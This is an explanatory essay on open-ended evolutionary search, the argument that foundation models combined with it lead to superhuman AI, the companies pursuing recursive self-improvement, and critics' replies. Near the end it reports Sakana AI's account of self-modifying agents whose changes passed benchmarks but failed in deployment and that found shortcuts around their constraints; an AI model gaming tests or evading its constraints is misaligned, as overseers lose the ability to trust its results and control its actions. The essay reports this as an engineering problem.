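# Open-ended search with foundation models as a path to superhuman AI

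## Evolutionary search, open-endedness and the problem of what is worth exploring

Open-ended search is the attempt to build computer systems that keep producing new and worthwhile things without working towards a fixed goal. Researchers call these things artifacts, and they can be programs, robot designs, proofs or practice tasks for other systems. The researchers take inspiration from biological evolution, which has produced new organisms for billions of years, and from human technology, where one invention keeps making others possible. The field grew out of artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in computers.

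Since 2022 researchers have been putting foundation models inside these searches. Foundation models, such as the language models behind chatbots, are large neural networks trained on broad data and usable for many tasks. Some researchers think the combination leads to superhuman AI, which would do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that any such AI would have to be open-ended, and they sketch a path to it through open-ended systems built on foundation models. Others think this route is unnecessary or doubt that it goes far enough. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing how these searches worked before foundation models and where they got stuck.

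### The evolutionary loop

Most of these systems run some version of an evolutionary loop. *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) puts bugs into a small program and tests what can repair it. The program receives four inputs, each 0 or 1, and should return 1 when an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. The correct version adds the inputs and takes the remainder after dividing by two. One of the bugs makes it divide by three instead.

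The search starts from a stored program, possibly a bad one. A mutation operator copies it and randomly changes part of the copy, such as a variable name or a number. An evaluator runs the copy on all sixteen possible inputs and counts the right answers, which gives the program's fitness. A selection rule then determines whether the copy enters the archive, the store of programs from which later copies are made. The loop repeats thousands or millions of times, and none of its steps requires knowledge of programming.

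### How a goal can mislead a search

The number of right answers is a very poor guide for this search, even though the goal is to get all sixteen right. A program that ignores its inputs and always answers 0 gets eight right, while the program that divides by three, one character away from perfect, gets five. A search that keeps the higher scorer therefore discards the nearly finished program and keeps the useless one. After that, partial progress doesn't raise the score, because a program that correctly handles three of the inputs and ignores the fourth also gets eight right.

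Researchers call an objective deceptive when it leads the search away from the solution like this. The search gets stuck at a local optimum, a point where no small change improves the score but a much better solution lies further away.

In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) argues that ambitious goals nearly always have this problem. He borrows an example from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who argued against objectives. Nobody could breed human intelligence out of bacteria by selecting the ones that do best on IQ tests, because the test gives no signal until something close to a child's mind already exists. Similarly, the microwave oven came out of radar research, and rewarding engineers for ever faster food heaters would not have produced it. Radar was a stepping stone, an artifact whose worth lies in what people could later build from it, and stepping stones often don't resemble what they lead to.

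Examples from the history of invention are easy to pick after the fact, and many useful things were invented by people who set out to make them. Clune grants this. He thinks a target works well enough when the learner is already near it, but he objects to distant goals.

Lehman and Stanley's own answer was novelty search, which drops the objective altogether. According to *Solution and Fitness Evolution (SAFE)* (2022), it is effectively an ordinary evolutionary algorithm with a measure of novelty where the fitness used to be. The standard example is a robot in a maze, and the distance between two robots' behaviours is simply the distance between the points where they end up. If b is a robot's end point and b₁ to bₖ are the k nearest end points of other robots, present and archived, then its novelty is the average distance:

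novelty(b) = [d(b, b₁) + … + d(b, bₖ)] / k

Suppose the maze has a dead end right beside the exit. A search that rewards closeness to the exit ends up with many robots stopped in the dead end. Under novelty search, the tenth robot to stop there scores almost nothing because other robots have stopped in nearly the same place, while a robot that stops in an unvisited corner scores highly. Eventually a robot reaches the exit, even though the search never rewarded getting closer to it.

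Novelty search depends heavily on what counts as a behaviour. Clune notes that comparing the numbers inside the robots' neural networks would be useless, because nearly endless settings of those numbers make a robot fall over at once. Even with a sensible measure, novelty search "becomes lost in unrestricted domains", according to *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012). A maze is a restricted domain because its walls limit which new behaviours are possible. Novelty search also doesn't reward a robot for doing an old thing better.

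### MAP-Elites: many goals at once

Quality-diversity search restores selection for performance, but only among similar solutions. It aims to produce a large collection of different solutions, each as good as possible for its kind. The standard algorithm is MAP-Elites, which *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) explains with robot designs. The user picks a measure of performance, such as speed, and a few features that should vary across designs, such as height and weight. The algorithm divides each feature into ranges to form a grid. Each cell holds its "elite", the fastest robot found so far within that range of heights and weights.

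The algorithm first generates some random designs, measures them, and puts each in its cell, keeping the faster one where two collide. With made-up speeds in metres per second, a small grid might then look like this:

| | Light | Medium weight | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Medium height | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Tall | empty | 0.7 | empty |

From here on, the algorithm repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, mutates a copy of its robot, measures the copy's height, weight and speed, and finds the cell it belongs to. Suppose it picks the tall robot of medium weight, and the mutation thins the copy's legs. The copy is tall and light, with a speed of only 0.4, but it goes into the grid because its cell is empty. Some steps later, the algorithm picks this slow robot, and a mutation shortens the new copy's legs. The new copy is light, of medium height, and has a speed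 of 1.0, so it replaces the robot in that cell, whose speed is 0.5. The fastest robot in the grid now descends from one of the slowest, which a search for speed alone would have discarded immediately.

Mouret and Clune call this movement between cells goal switching. They cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than a separate search for each cell did, as one would expect if stepping stones matter. Some cells may never be filled, either because such a robot is physically impossible or because the search doesn't find one. Mouret (2018) says in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that MAP-Elites needs a great many evaluations, and aims to reduce the number.

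Clune reports that a robot that had built up such a collection of gaits could recover from substantial damage in one or two minutes. But a person still chooses the grid, the performance measure and the world in which the robots walk, and there is nothing left to search for once the grid is full of good robots.

### POET: making the problems as well as the solutions

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) evolves two-dimensional obstacle courses as well as the walkers that cross them. Each walker is a simulated two-legged robot controlled by a small neural network. A short list of numbers sets each course's stump height, gap width, step height, number of steps and ground roughness. The system begins with flat ground and an untrained walker, then repeats three operations.

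1. It makes new courses by mutating the numbers of existing ones whose walkers already do well. A new course joins only if the walker that starts on it scores between 50 and 300, so that it is neither hopeless nor trivial, and the most novel candidates have priority. When the population is full, the oldest courses drop out.
2. It trains every walker a little on its own course.
3. It tries walkers on each other's courses. Where a visitor beats the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

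One example from the experiments shows how the third step helps. A walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along half kneeling, which worked well enough there that it was under no pressure to stand. A copy of it went to a mutated course with small stumps, where it kept tripping and, over several hundred iterations, learned to stand up and jump. This upright walker then transferred back to the flat course and replaced the kneeling one. After further training it scored 349, compared with 309 for the kneeling walker given the same amount of computation.

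Wang and colleagues count a course as solved when the walker reaches the end with at least 230 points. When they ran the same training algorithm directly on three of POET's harder courses, the best scores in five runs on each were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. Walkers lose 100 points for falling, so they had learned to stop in front of the first difficult obstacle until time ran out. A hand-made curriculum of gradually harder courses, using as much computation as POET, often reached the easiest of three difficulty classes but not the other two. With transfers switched off, POET solved no courses in the hardest class.

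These comparisons favor POET because the test courses were ones it had already invented and solved. POET never had to solve a course that someone else had chosen, as its rivals did, and Wang and colleagues say it cannot guarantee doing so. The experiments do support the narrower claim that a branching search can learn some skills that the same training algorithm cannot learn alone, at least for one walker in one simple world.

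### Why it levels off

POET describes each course with numbers that all have a maximum, such as the width of a gap or the height of a stump, so it runs out of new courses to make. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman et al., 2020) measured this by counting the courses that were neither too hard nor too easy for any walker so far and that the system later solved. For the original POET, the count stopped rising after about 20,000 iterations.

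Their fix was a richer encoding. A small neural network now generates the ground by taking a horizontal position and returning a height. Mutation can add parts to the network, so there is no fixed limit on how complex the landscapes can become. The old measure of novelty compared stump heights and gap widths, so it no longer worked. The new one compares how the walkers rank on each course. A walker that holds one leg in the air comes last on flat ground, where the habit wastes energy, and first among tall stumps, where it helps. If the walkers rank in an unfamiliar order on a new course, that course probably poses a new kind of challenge. The measure uses no knowledge of terrain, so it could work in other environments. On the old courses, it needed about 82% more computation than the hand-made measure to get the same results.

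With these changes, the count kept rising almost linearly until the runs ended at 60,000 iterations, though somewhat more slowly after 30,000. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to harder courses that take longer to learn. They still expect the count to level off eventually, because this walker can physically cross only so many obstacle courses, but they attribute that limit to the domain and call the algorithm itself "arguably unbounded". The experiment shows that removing one limit delayed the plateau beyond the end of the runs. The algorithm may be unbounded, but testing that would require a domain that is unbounded too.

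Lehman and colleagues call the two cases weak and strong open-endedness. In the weak kind, interesting discoveries continue for a while and then stop as the possibilities run out. In the strong kind, they would never stop, and someone who came back after a million years would find the products more interesting than before. In June 2022 they wrote that no algorithm came close to the strong kind, and they counted Enhanced POET among the weak. Hughes and colleagues give a formal definition of open-endedness, based on whether the artifacts stay both novel and learnable to a given observer.

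### AI-generating algorithms

Clune, who worked on both versions of POET, had a much larger goal than producing good walkers. His 2019 paper proposes AI-generating algorithms, which start simple and learn their way to general AI. He contrasts them with the "manual approach", in which researchers invent the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and hope that somebody will eventually fit them together. An AI-generating algorithm would learn three things that people usually design: the architecture of the neural network, the learning algorithm that trains it, and the environments in which it learns. Clune thought the third was the hardest and least studied, and POET was a first step towards it.

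Clune has two main arguments for his approach. The first is that hand-designed parts of machine learning systems have tended to lose out to learned ones once there was enough data and computing power, as happened in computer vision from about 2012. The second is that Darwinian evolution, a very simple process, produced the human mind. This shows that such a process can succeed given a planet and billions of years, but it is little evidence of what one could do with a data centre. Clune concedes that evolution used "unfathomable amounts of computation" and bets that researchers can find shortcuts that reduce this by many orders of magnitude. He thought, with high uncertainty, that his path was more likely than the manual one to reach general AI first.

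Clune also saw that, to go beyond POET's obstacle courses, an environment generator would need an encoding that can express any possible learning environment. But the more such an encoding can express, the larger the share of worthless environments in it, and the more the search depends on how the system chooses among them. He wrote that he did not know what the generator's reward should be.

### Two problems the older methods left open

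Programs are the obvious candidate for an encoding without a ceiling, since code can describe any terrain, game, task or agent, but random mutation works very badly on code. A small change to a number in a neural network usually changes its behaviour only a little, whereas one wrong character can stop a program from running, and a useful change often needs several edits that fit together. When Lehman and colleagues put five bugs into the four-input program described earlier, none of 100,000 single mutations by a conventional random operator repaired it. People who evolved programs had mostly coped by choosing in advance which functions and variables evolution could use, which again limits what it can produce.

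The other problem is knowing what is worth keeping. Novelty alone is not enough, because each frame of static on a badly tuned television differs from every frame before it, and a system that rewards only difference could watch static forever. Hughes and colleagues use this example as a case that any good definition of open-endedness has to exclude. Adding a measure of quality helps only where someone can write one down, which is hard even for modest artifacts. Togelius, Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games*, point out that judging a game level usually means playing it, and that writing code to judge it is often even harder.

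Enhanced POET's ranking measure is a partial answer. Clune suggested another, which is to reward environments in which agents make progress and in which what they learned elsewhere gives them a head start. Either would filter out static. But both measure what is instructive for a system's own agents, and an agent could keep learning from an endless supply of puzzles that no person would care about. Clune left open how to restrict a generator to environments that people find interesting or that help with real problems.

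Language models seemed to offer a way to address both problems. A language model is a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text and code to predict what comes next. Its training data can include public records of programmers' edits, each with a short note explaining the edit's purpose. A model that has learned to predict such edits can propose changes like those a programmer would make, and Lehman and colleagues used one in place of the random mutation operator. Human writing also contains plenty of evidence about what people find surprising, useful or dull. Hughes and colleagues assume that models trained on this writing have absorbed human notions of interestingness, and could therefore both vary the artifacts and choose which ones to keep.

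## The case for joining open-ended search to foundation models

Hughes and colleagues turned this hope into an explicit argument in a position paper, which contains no experiments. All eight worked at Google DeepMind when they presented it in 2024 at ICML, a machine learning conference. They claim that any superhuman AI must be open-ended. This depends heavily on what "open-ended" means, so they start with a definition.

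### A definition based on prediction

Imagine a system that produces artifacts one after another, and an observer who tries to predict the ones still to come. After seeing the first t artifacts, the observer predicts artifact number T. The expected loss ℓ(t,T) measures how far off that prediction will be on average. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with ℓ(t,T′) > ℓ(t,T).
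- Learnability: for every T and every t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′,T) < ℓ(t,T).

Novelty means that after an observer stops watching, every future artifact is eventually followed by one that is harder for the observer to predict. Learnability means that each artifact the observer sees makes all later ones easier to predict.

Suppose a laboratory publishes a series of papers, and each paper uses all the tricks in the previous one plus a new one. Let the loss be the number of tricks in a paper that the reader has never met. Someone who has read the first t papers will find T − t unfamiliar tricks in paper T, so ℓ(t,T) = T − t:

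| | Paper 5 | Paper 6 | Paper 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After reading 2 papers | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| After reading 3 papers | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| After reading 4 papers | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The rise in the numbers along each row is novelty, and the fall down each column is learnability. If the laboratory never stops, it is open-ended for this reader.

Television static fails on novelty. When every frame comes from the same random distribution, frame 1,000 is exactly as hard to predict as frame 10, so the rows are flat. An observer who doesn't know the distribution can learn it, so the columns fall until only chance is left. If someone keeps switching to new channels, each with its own arbitrary distribution, each switch can bring a surprise, but the earlier channels don't help predict the next one. The columns therefore don't fall, and the system fails on learnability.

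Hughes and colleagues put interestingness into the loss, not the definition. The interesting parts of an artifact are the ones the observer tries to predict. A research student, for example, would pay close attention to a paper's new method and ignore its font. The observer must fix the loss before knowing anything about the system. Otherwise the student could call any stack of papers open-ended by leaving it unread and inventing a better line of research herself.

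A system can be open-ended for one observer but not another. If a system designs aircraft, a mouse may find the designs novel but can't learn from them, while an aerospace student finds them new and can learn from them. A superintelligent alien could follow the designs easily but would find nothing new in them. Hughes and colleagues also allow for temporary open-endedness. They call AdA, a DeepMind agent that learns from a huge set of generated games, open-ended with a time horizon of about one month, because its novelty starts to level off after that much training.

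### The argument

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, is one of their main examples of an open-ended system. The artifacts here are the successive versions of the program during training. Expert players find its moves surprising and do better against it after studying them, yet it goes on to find strategies that beat even players who have learned from its earlier ones. It is also superhuman, but only at Go, and the rules that confine it to the board are what make the search manageable. POET's obstacle courses are open-ended in a similarly narrow way. Foundation models are general, but by this definition they are not open-ended. Hughes and colleagues want a system that is both, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

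1. Superhuman AI must make discoveries. By definition it does a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match, and open-ended invention is how people acquired their own knowledge and technology.
2. A model trained on fixed data is not open-ended. If the model could learn the distribution of the data, an observer could learn it too, and the model's output would then stop being novel.
3. Pretrained models supply the two things that open-ended search lacked outside narrow domains, a general way to vary artifacts and a human sense of which ones to keep.
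4. So the fastest path to superhuman AI is to combine foundation models with open-ended algorithms, and to let the combined system collect its own data as it goes.

Hughes and colleagues doubt that anyone could efficiently collect the data needed for superhuman AI in advance, though they accept that if such a system is ever built, everything it learned from will amount to a dataset. They think a system learns to make discoveries by making them, because it has to keep adapting to what it has already produced and to what its observer has learned. Written records seldom preserve how an idea developed or an invention came about, so they are poor material for learning how to make discoveries.

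They also expected the gains from scaling up models on passive data alone to "soon plateau". This forecast is hard to check because reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own actions, is one of the routes they recommend. If a pretrained model keeps improving after a developer adds reinforcement learning, that neither refutes the forecast nor shows that the model needed open-ended search.

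I would put the weakest link at the word "fastest".

Hughes and colleagues describe what passive training lacks, but they don't compare this combination with other ways of supplying it, such as human researchers continuing to design better training methods. Instead, they appeal to the scientific method. Since the Enlightenment, people have made rapid progress by proposing hypotheses, testing them against evidence and adding the results to what they know. This is a good reason to expect such a loop to be powerful, but it doesn't show how much of the loop a machine has to run by itself.

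### Four routes

Hughes and colleagues sketch four overlapping ways to build the combination and think that only a few steps may remain.

The first is reinforcement learning. An agent in a rich environment has too many things to try, so it needs guidance about what to explore. A foundation model can act as a "proxy observer" and steer the agent towards things that a person would find new and learnable. An early example is Voyager, an agent that plays the game Minecraft. A language model sets it a series of tasks, improves its attempts through repeated prompting, and stores the skills that work in a library for reuse, without changing the model's parameters.

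A self-improving model produces new hypotheses, solutions or training data, judges them, and learns from the results. By 2024 models could criticise and revise their own answers and debug their own code. To keep improving, a model needs a way to evaluate its own performance that still works as its abilities grow.

Task generation supplies the problems. The system keeps adjusting their difficulty so that they stay challenging but learnable, much as POET did with its courses. Foundation models widen the choice of problems because an agent can now practise on the internet or inside a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the results of an action.

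The most direct descendants of the older work are evolutionary algorithms that use a language model to mutate and select prompts, texts or programs. FunSearch evolved programs that represent new mathematical knowledge, and Eureka evolved reward functions used to teach complex control skills. Both worked in specific domains, and Hughes and colleagues called making code evolution more general an open problem.

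All of these routes need a way to tell a good result from a bad one. The rules of Go determine who wins, and a computer can run a program or check a formal proof. Testing a new theory in biology may take months of laboratory work, and using the model's own rating of the theory instead is much faster but less reliable.

### Does superhuman skill require endless discovery?

A program could outperform every human at a wide range of tasks, such as translation, bookkeeping, driving and medical diagnosis, without learning anything after its release or discovering anything. Go is an even clearer example, because a program that played it perfectly would have nothing left to discover about the game.

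Hughes and colleagues make a related point when they compare their idea with Clune's AI-generating algorithms. If such an algorithm had the goal of passing a Turing test, in which a machine has to convince people in conversation that it is human, it could stop producing anything new once it succeeded. A system can therefore have general ability, at least at the human level, without being open-ended.

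It seems reasonable to count scientific research and engineering among "a wide range of tasks". A machine that no human can match at research has to make discoveries, and much of the interest in superhuman AI comes from the hope that it would. But it doesn't have to make them endlessly. Even the best human scientist has a finite career, while society keeps accumulating knowledge across generations. An AI could outdo every individual scientist and still stop making discoveries after a century. The premise holds if it requires open-endedness only over a long time horizon, which is probably all that the practical argument needs.

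Open-endedness doesn't guarantee superhuman skill across a whole domain. Researchers have found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, and are simple enough for amateurs to learn. Hughes and colleagues accept that a system can keep producing novel and learnable strategies while leaving large parts of a game unexplored.

### Open-ended for whom?

An average Go player who watches AlphaZero train will eventually stop learning from it, because its style becomes too strange to help with their own game. AlphaZero is then no longer open-ended for that player. Hughes and colleagues accept that, more generally, a system stops being open-ended for humans once they can no longer understand what it produces, even if it keeps making discoveries.

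This is a problem for their main claim. Suppose a machine cured diseases by methods that no person could follow, even after years of study. It would surely be superhuman, but it would not be open-ended for human observers, so open-endedness for humans can't be essential to superhuman AI.

There are two ways to defend the claim. One is to let the AI be the observer, which the definition allows even when the AI is observing itself. Hughes and colleagues expect that a superhuman AI with a better memory might find itself open-ended long after people had lost track. The other is to read the claim as a claim about which systems people should build. Hughes and colleagues say that any open-ended system worth building should help human observers keep up with it, so that it is safe and useful. Both readings are reasonable, but showing that a superhuman AI must be open-ended to itself doesn't show that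 it will be open-ended to anyone else.

The premise about fixed data also depends on the observer. Foundation models fail the test when the observer can model their whole training dataset, which no human can do. Hughes and colleagues grant that people may find these models open-ended across a broad enough range of subjects, because people forget. It isn't fair to judge language models by an ideal observer and AlphaGo by a human one, since AlphaGo would also fail if the observer were an oracle that knew the perfect strategy and so never found its play novel.

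They answer by narrowing the subject. On planning tasks, for instance, people could see that the models of the time had trouble producing new and correct solutions. This makes the comparison fair, but it turns a proof from the definition into an empirical claim about particular models, which might not hold for later ones.

### Can anyone measure it?

Researchers in artificial life disagree about whether open-endedness can be measured. Hughes and colleagues explicitly reject Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham's 2023 claim that no one can quantify it. *Modelling and measuring open-endedness* (Stepney, 2021) applied a model of open-endedness to the concept itself and found that the concept expanded as a result. *Open-Endedness* (Stepney and Beslon, 2016) describes an approach that sorts novelty into variation, innovation and emergence, whereas Hughes and colleagues use a single scale of surprise.

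A fixed scale can miss new kinds of thing. A naturalist who scored each new species by size and shape would have nowhere to record that one of them could talk. The definition requires the observer to choose the loss in advance, so the measure could stay flat even when the system produced a new kind of thing.

The inequalities are also too easy to satisfy in some cases. One example is a walker who tosses a fair coin every second and steps one metre left or right depending on the result. An observer who has watched for t seconds can do no better than guess that the walker will be in the same place at second T. The expected squared error of that guess is T − t, the same loss as for the laboratory and its papers. The walk is therefore open-ended by the definition for anyone who cares about the walker's position.

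Hughes and colleagues could reply in two ways. First, most people don't care about the exact position of a random walker, so their loss would be different. Second, an observer could subtract the error due to pure chance, as Hughes and colleagues suggest for practical measurements, and in this case no error would remain. But the error due to chance is easy to calculate for coin tosses and much harder to calculate for a research laboratory.

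Artificial life researchers have faced this kind of problem before. In 2019 Hintze presented a simple evolving program and claimed that it met all the proposed requirements for open-ended evolution. Hintze concluded that researchers should define complexity and diversity properly and stop pursuing open-endedness for its own sake. *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)* (2020) defends that pursuit but agrees that the field needs precise definitions.

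In other cases the definition is too strict. If one of the laboratory's papers does not help predict a later one, the loss does not fall at that step and the laboratory does not count as open-ended. Hughes and colleagues call their learnability condition "rather strict" and offer a weaker one, in which the loss may fail to fall with some small probability δ. They leave open how δ should depend on the length of the history.

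Hughes and colleagues defend the definition by arguing that it becomes objective once someone names the observer. To test whether a system is open-ended for humans, researchers can measure how well humans predict its output. They could also use a language model as the judge, or train a separate model on the artifacts as the system produces them. Hughes and colleagues also suggest that all reasonable observers might eventually agree if they approximate Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that favours simpler explanations. But observers who predict equally well can still disagree about which features are worth predicting.

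Dependence on an observer seems more of a strength than a weakness for practical work, because it forces researchers to say who is supposed to find the artifacts new and useful, and for how long. An experiment could show that a group of mathematicians kept learning from a system for a year, whereas no finite experiment can show that a system will remain open-ended forever.

### The companies betting on it

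Tim Rocktäschel, a co-author of the DeepMind paper, and Jeff Clune helped develop this case and have since co-founded a company based on it, Recursive Superintelligence, with six others. Its chief executive is co-founder Richard Socher, who also ran the search company You.com. The other founders, according to GV, one of its lead investors, are Alexey Dosovitskiy, Josh Tobin, Caiming Xiong, Yuandong Tian and Tim Shi.

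The company came out of stealth in May 2026 with $650 million in funding at a valuation of $4.65 billion. GV and Greycroft led the round, and Nvidia and AMD's venture arm took part, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026) reports that it had fewer than 30 people at the time and offices in London and San Francisco.

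Socher had already summarized the thesis in January, in Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026): "AI is code, and AI can code." The company's home page makes a longer case from the same two arguments as Clune's 2019 paper: evolution provides a precedent, and learned methods have a record of replacing hand-designed ones. Recursive claims that biological and cultural evolution both grow an archive of "interestingly different discoveries" and "have no ceiling". It concludes that the fastest path to superintelligence is AI that recursively improves itself through open-ended algorithms, starting with AI research and then moving to the other sciences.

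This thesis combines recursive self-improvement with open-ended search, though neither requires the other. Der Spiegel (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as a model that programs a more powerful copy of itself, which then does the same. If each copy only had to beat the last, the process could get stuck at a local optimum, like any other search for a higher score. The open-ended version also keeps copies that are different but not yet better, in case they lead to better ones later.

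Rocktäschel gives another motive, which The Decoder traces to the novelist Stanisław Lem. Lem imagined an "information barrier", the point at which knowledge grows too fast for people to keep up with or use. Recursive hopes to break through this barrier by automating the scientific method. That is hard to reconcile with the definition of open-endedness Rocktäschel helped to write, because discoveries that people can't keep up with are no longer learnable for them.

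The company had published no concrete technical results when it launched. In July it agreed to run its automated research system on Amazon's cloud in a deal worth $410 million over several years. Amazon's *Recursive Signs $410 Million Multi-Year Collaboration with AWS to Scale Self-Improving AI* (2026) mentions the company's first benchmark records and quotes Socher's prediction that the system's advantage "will compound" as its research loops run on their own.

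Its first model, Flint, followed in October 2026. Flint is a free coding model that runs on a laptop, and the company says a small team of people and agents built it in under four months. Recursive's *Introducing Flint* credits the company's "Eureka Machine" with help on nearly every part of the work. This system proposes ideas, implements and tests them, and uses the results to decide what to try next. For example, it started with a design with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time, and tried other configurations. It settled on 40 billion parameters with 2.5 billion active, which appeared to offer the best combination of speed and coding performance among those it tested.

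Constantin (2026), in *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*, attributes the account of the Eureka Machine's role to Recursive, the company behind Flint. Even if accurate, the account describes a search with clear targets, which is a much easier problem than deciding what is worth discovering. It also doesn't show that Flint made the Eureka Machine better at research. Recursive calls Flint a starting point and says it is working towards a research process that improves with each model.

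The large AI laboratories also use AI in their research, but none of them had made recursive self-improvement its core business, according to The Next Web (2026). Clune took this step although he thinks the risks are tremendous. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he says that superintelligence could cure all diseases and create abundance, and that he expects the benefits to outweigh the harms. He also believes that humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI, so he would rather help make it safe. These are reasons to work on the technology if it's coming anyway, but they don't establish whether open-ended search will produce it.

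Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, has a similar programme but makes a different assumption about computing power. *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* announces the company's laboratory for recursive self-improvement and a four-phase plan. The company first wants to build models designed for agents from the start, then use them in an "AI Scientist" that carries out whole research projects. In the third phase, agents would write, test and verify the code of their own underlying models. In the fourth, the method would become cheap enough for countries and institutions that don't have giant computing clusters.

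The company's main evidence for that last hope is ShinkaEvolve, its code-evolution program, which it says solved complex optimisation problems with only 150 samples. But testing a sample takes little compute when it is a small program that runs in seconds. Testing a new way to train a large model may require an expensive training run, and a modest budget might not cover 150 of those.

Sakana AI's support for the idea is not fully independent of Recursive's. It developed the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, with researchers at the University of British Columbia, and GV says that Clune and four Recursive employees were among the authors. Sakana AI also reports failures from two years of building such systems. Some changes that agents made to themselves passed benchmarks but failed in deployment, and some agents found shortcuts around their constraints. The company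 calls such failures the central engineering problem of recursive self-improvement.

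## The case that this route is unnecessary or cannot get far enough

Some critics think open-ended search is unnecessary because language models keep improving without archives or judges of interestingness. Others think a search built on these models will stop short of superhuman AI, because a model trained on human writing tends to propose and rate highly what people already know, and because nobody has a reliable way to tell whether its new ideas are any good.

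### Stronger models and well-posed problems

When a solution takes several steps, an archive of partial results helps a weak model much more than a strong one. Suppose a program needs three independent changes, and a model finds each one in 1 attempt out of 100. Making all three at once takes about a million attempts on average. If the search can store each partial success and build on it, it needs only about 300, a reduction by a factor of more than 3,000. A stronger model that finds each change in half its attempts needs about 8 attempts to make all three at once and about 6 with storage.

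A judge of interestingness may also be unnecessary, since people already know of plenty of problems worth solving. A developer can improve a model without an archive or a measure of novelty, by using reinforcement learning on well-posed problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes out an answer, the program checks it, and training makes the kind of text that led to correct answers more likely. Salvaggio (2026) explains in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that this also makes the text longer, as the model works through intermediate steps and so uses more computation when answering a question.

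Recent history seems to support this view. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), both writing at Meta, list past advances in the field, such as a large labelled image collection paired with a new neural network, and later checkable reasoning tasks paired with reinforcement learning. Human researchers found each combination after many dead ends. Weston and Foerster conclude that AI built to collaborate with researchers will reach superintelligence faster and more safely than AI that improves itself alone, which contradicts the claim that open-ended algorithms are the fastest path. They base this conclusion on the complementary strengths of people and machines and don't measure either path. Foerster and Clune both worked on *The AI Scientist*, a system meant to automate research, so Foerster isn't opposed to automated research as such.

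However, the example with three changes keeps the problem fixed while the model improves. In practice, researchers move on to harder problems, where even the stronger model may find each step only once in 100 attempts, and storage becomes valuable again. Even then, keeping only the best program so far would work as well as keeping a diverse archive, unless one of the steps temporarily lowers the score. The dispute is therefore partly about how often hard problems require such a step. Researchers can test this by giving the same model the same budget with and without the evolutionary machinery, and a study of simple baselines has begun to do so for code evolution.

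### The 2024 forecast and what followed

Hughes and colleagues predicted a plateau only for scaling on passive data alone, and they gave no date. The best long record to compare with this forecast is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. The edition based on data from 1 September 2026 separates reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, from earlier models. These are some of the record holders within each group:

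| Released | Model | Group | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | Non-reasoning | 128.8 |
| December 2024 | o1 | Reasoning | 142.7 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | Non-reasoning | 137.6 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Reasoning | 150.0 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Reasoning | 162.5 |

Frontier capability did not plateau. Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The non-reasoning trend was still rising at its last model, GPT-4.5, although that model scored five points below o1, which was two months older. The trend ends there because Epoch AI counts every later model as a reasoning model. It is also an imperfect test of the forecast, because developers had long been fine-tuning their models after training them on passive data.

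No one has isolated how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning and inference-time computation. A crude estimate assumes the older trend of 6 points a year would have continued, which would have produced a gain of about 10 points between September 2024 and June 2026. The actual rate of 14 points a year produced about 24. The remaining 14 points, more than half the gain, would then come from whatever was new about reasoning models. The true share could be larger, because the older trend might have slowed, or smaller, because the newer models also benefited from more computing power and other algorithmic improvements. The estimate can't separate better training from longer thinking, since reasoning models have both.

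The timing is only loosely suggestive. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, finds that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. It says the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of those models and with laboratories' growing interest in reinforcement learning. There is better evidence that laboratories changed how they use their computing power. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI* that the later stages of training, which often use artificial reinforcement learning tasks and carefully selected data, have started to match or overtake general pretraining as the most expensive part.

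Supporters of open-ended search can therefore say that progress sped up once models began to learn from the results of their own attempts, as Hughes and colleagues had recommended. Critics can say that the successful method was the least open-ended one available, since it used set questions with known answers and kept no archive. The index isn't enough to settle this disagreement, because benchmarks mostly consist of questions whose answers somebody already knows, and a rising score on them is weak evidence about whether models can make discoveries.

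The two methods are also becoming harder to tell apart. Weston and Foerster describe model-written training data and language models used as judges as standard parts of frontier systems. If a laboratory's software invents tasks, keeps the ones that are neither too easy nor too hard, and trains a model on them, it does much of what POET did. This leaves open whether also looking for *interesting* tasks would help.

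### One ingredient among several

*From AGI to ASI* comes from Google DeepMind, like the 2024 position paper, but from a different group of researchers. They ask how AI might develop from human-level general intelligence to superintelligence, which they describe as more capable than large organisations of people. They discuss four pathways:

- Scaling up computing power, models and data.
- New paradigms, such as a completely different architecture or training method.
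- Large groups of AI agents that are more capable together than any one of them is alone.
- Recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

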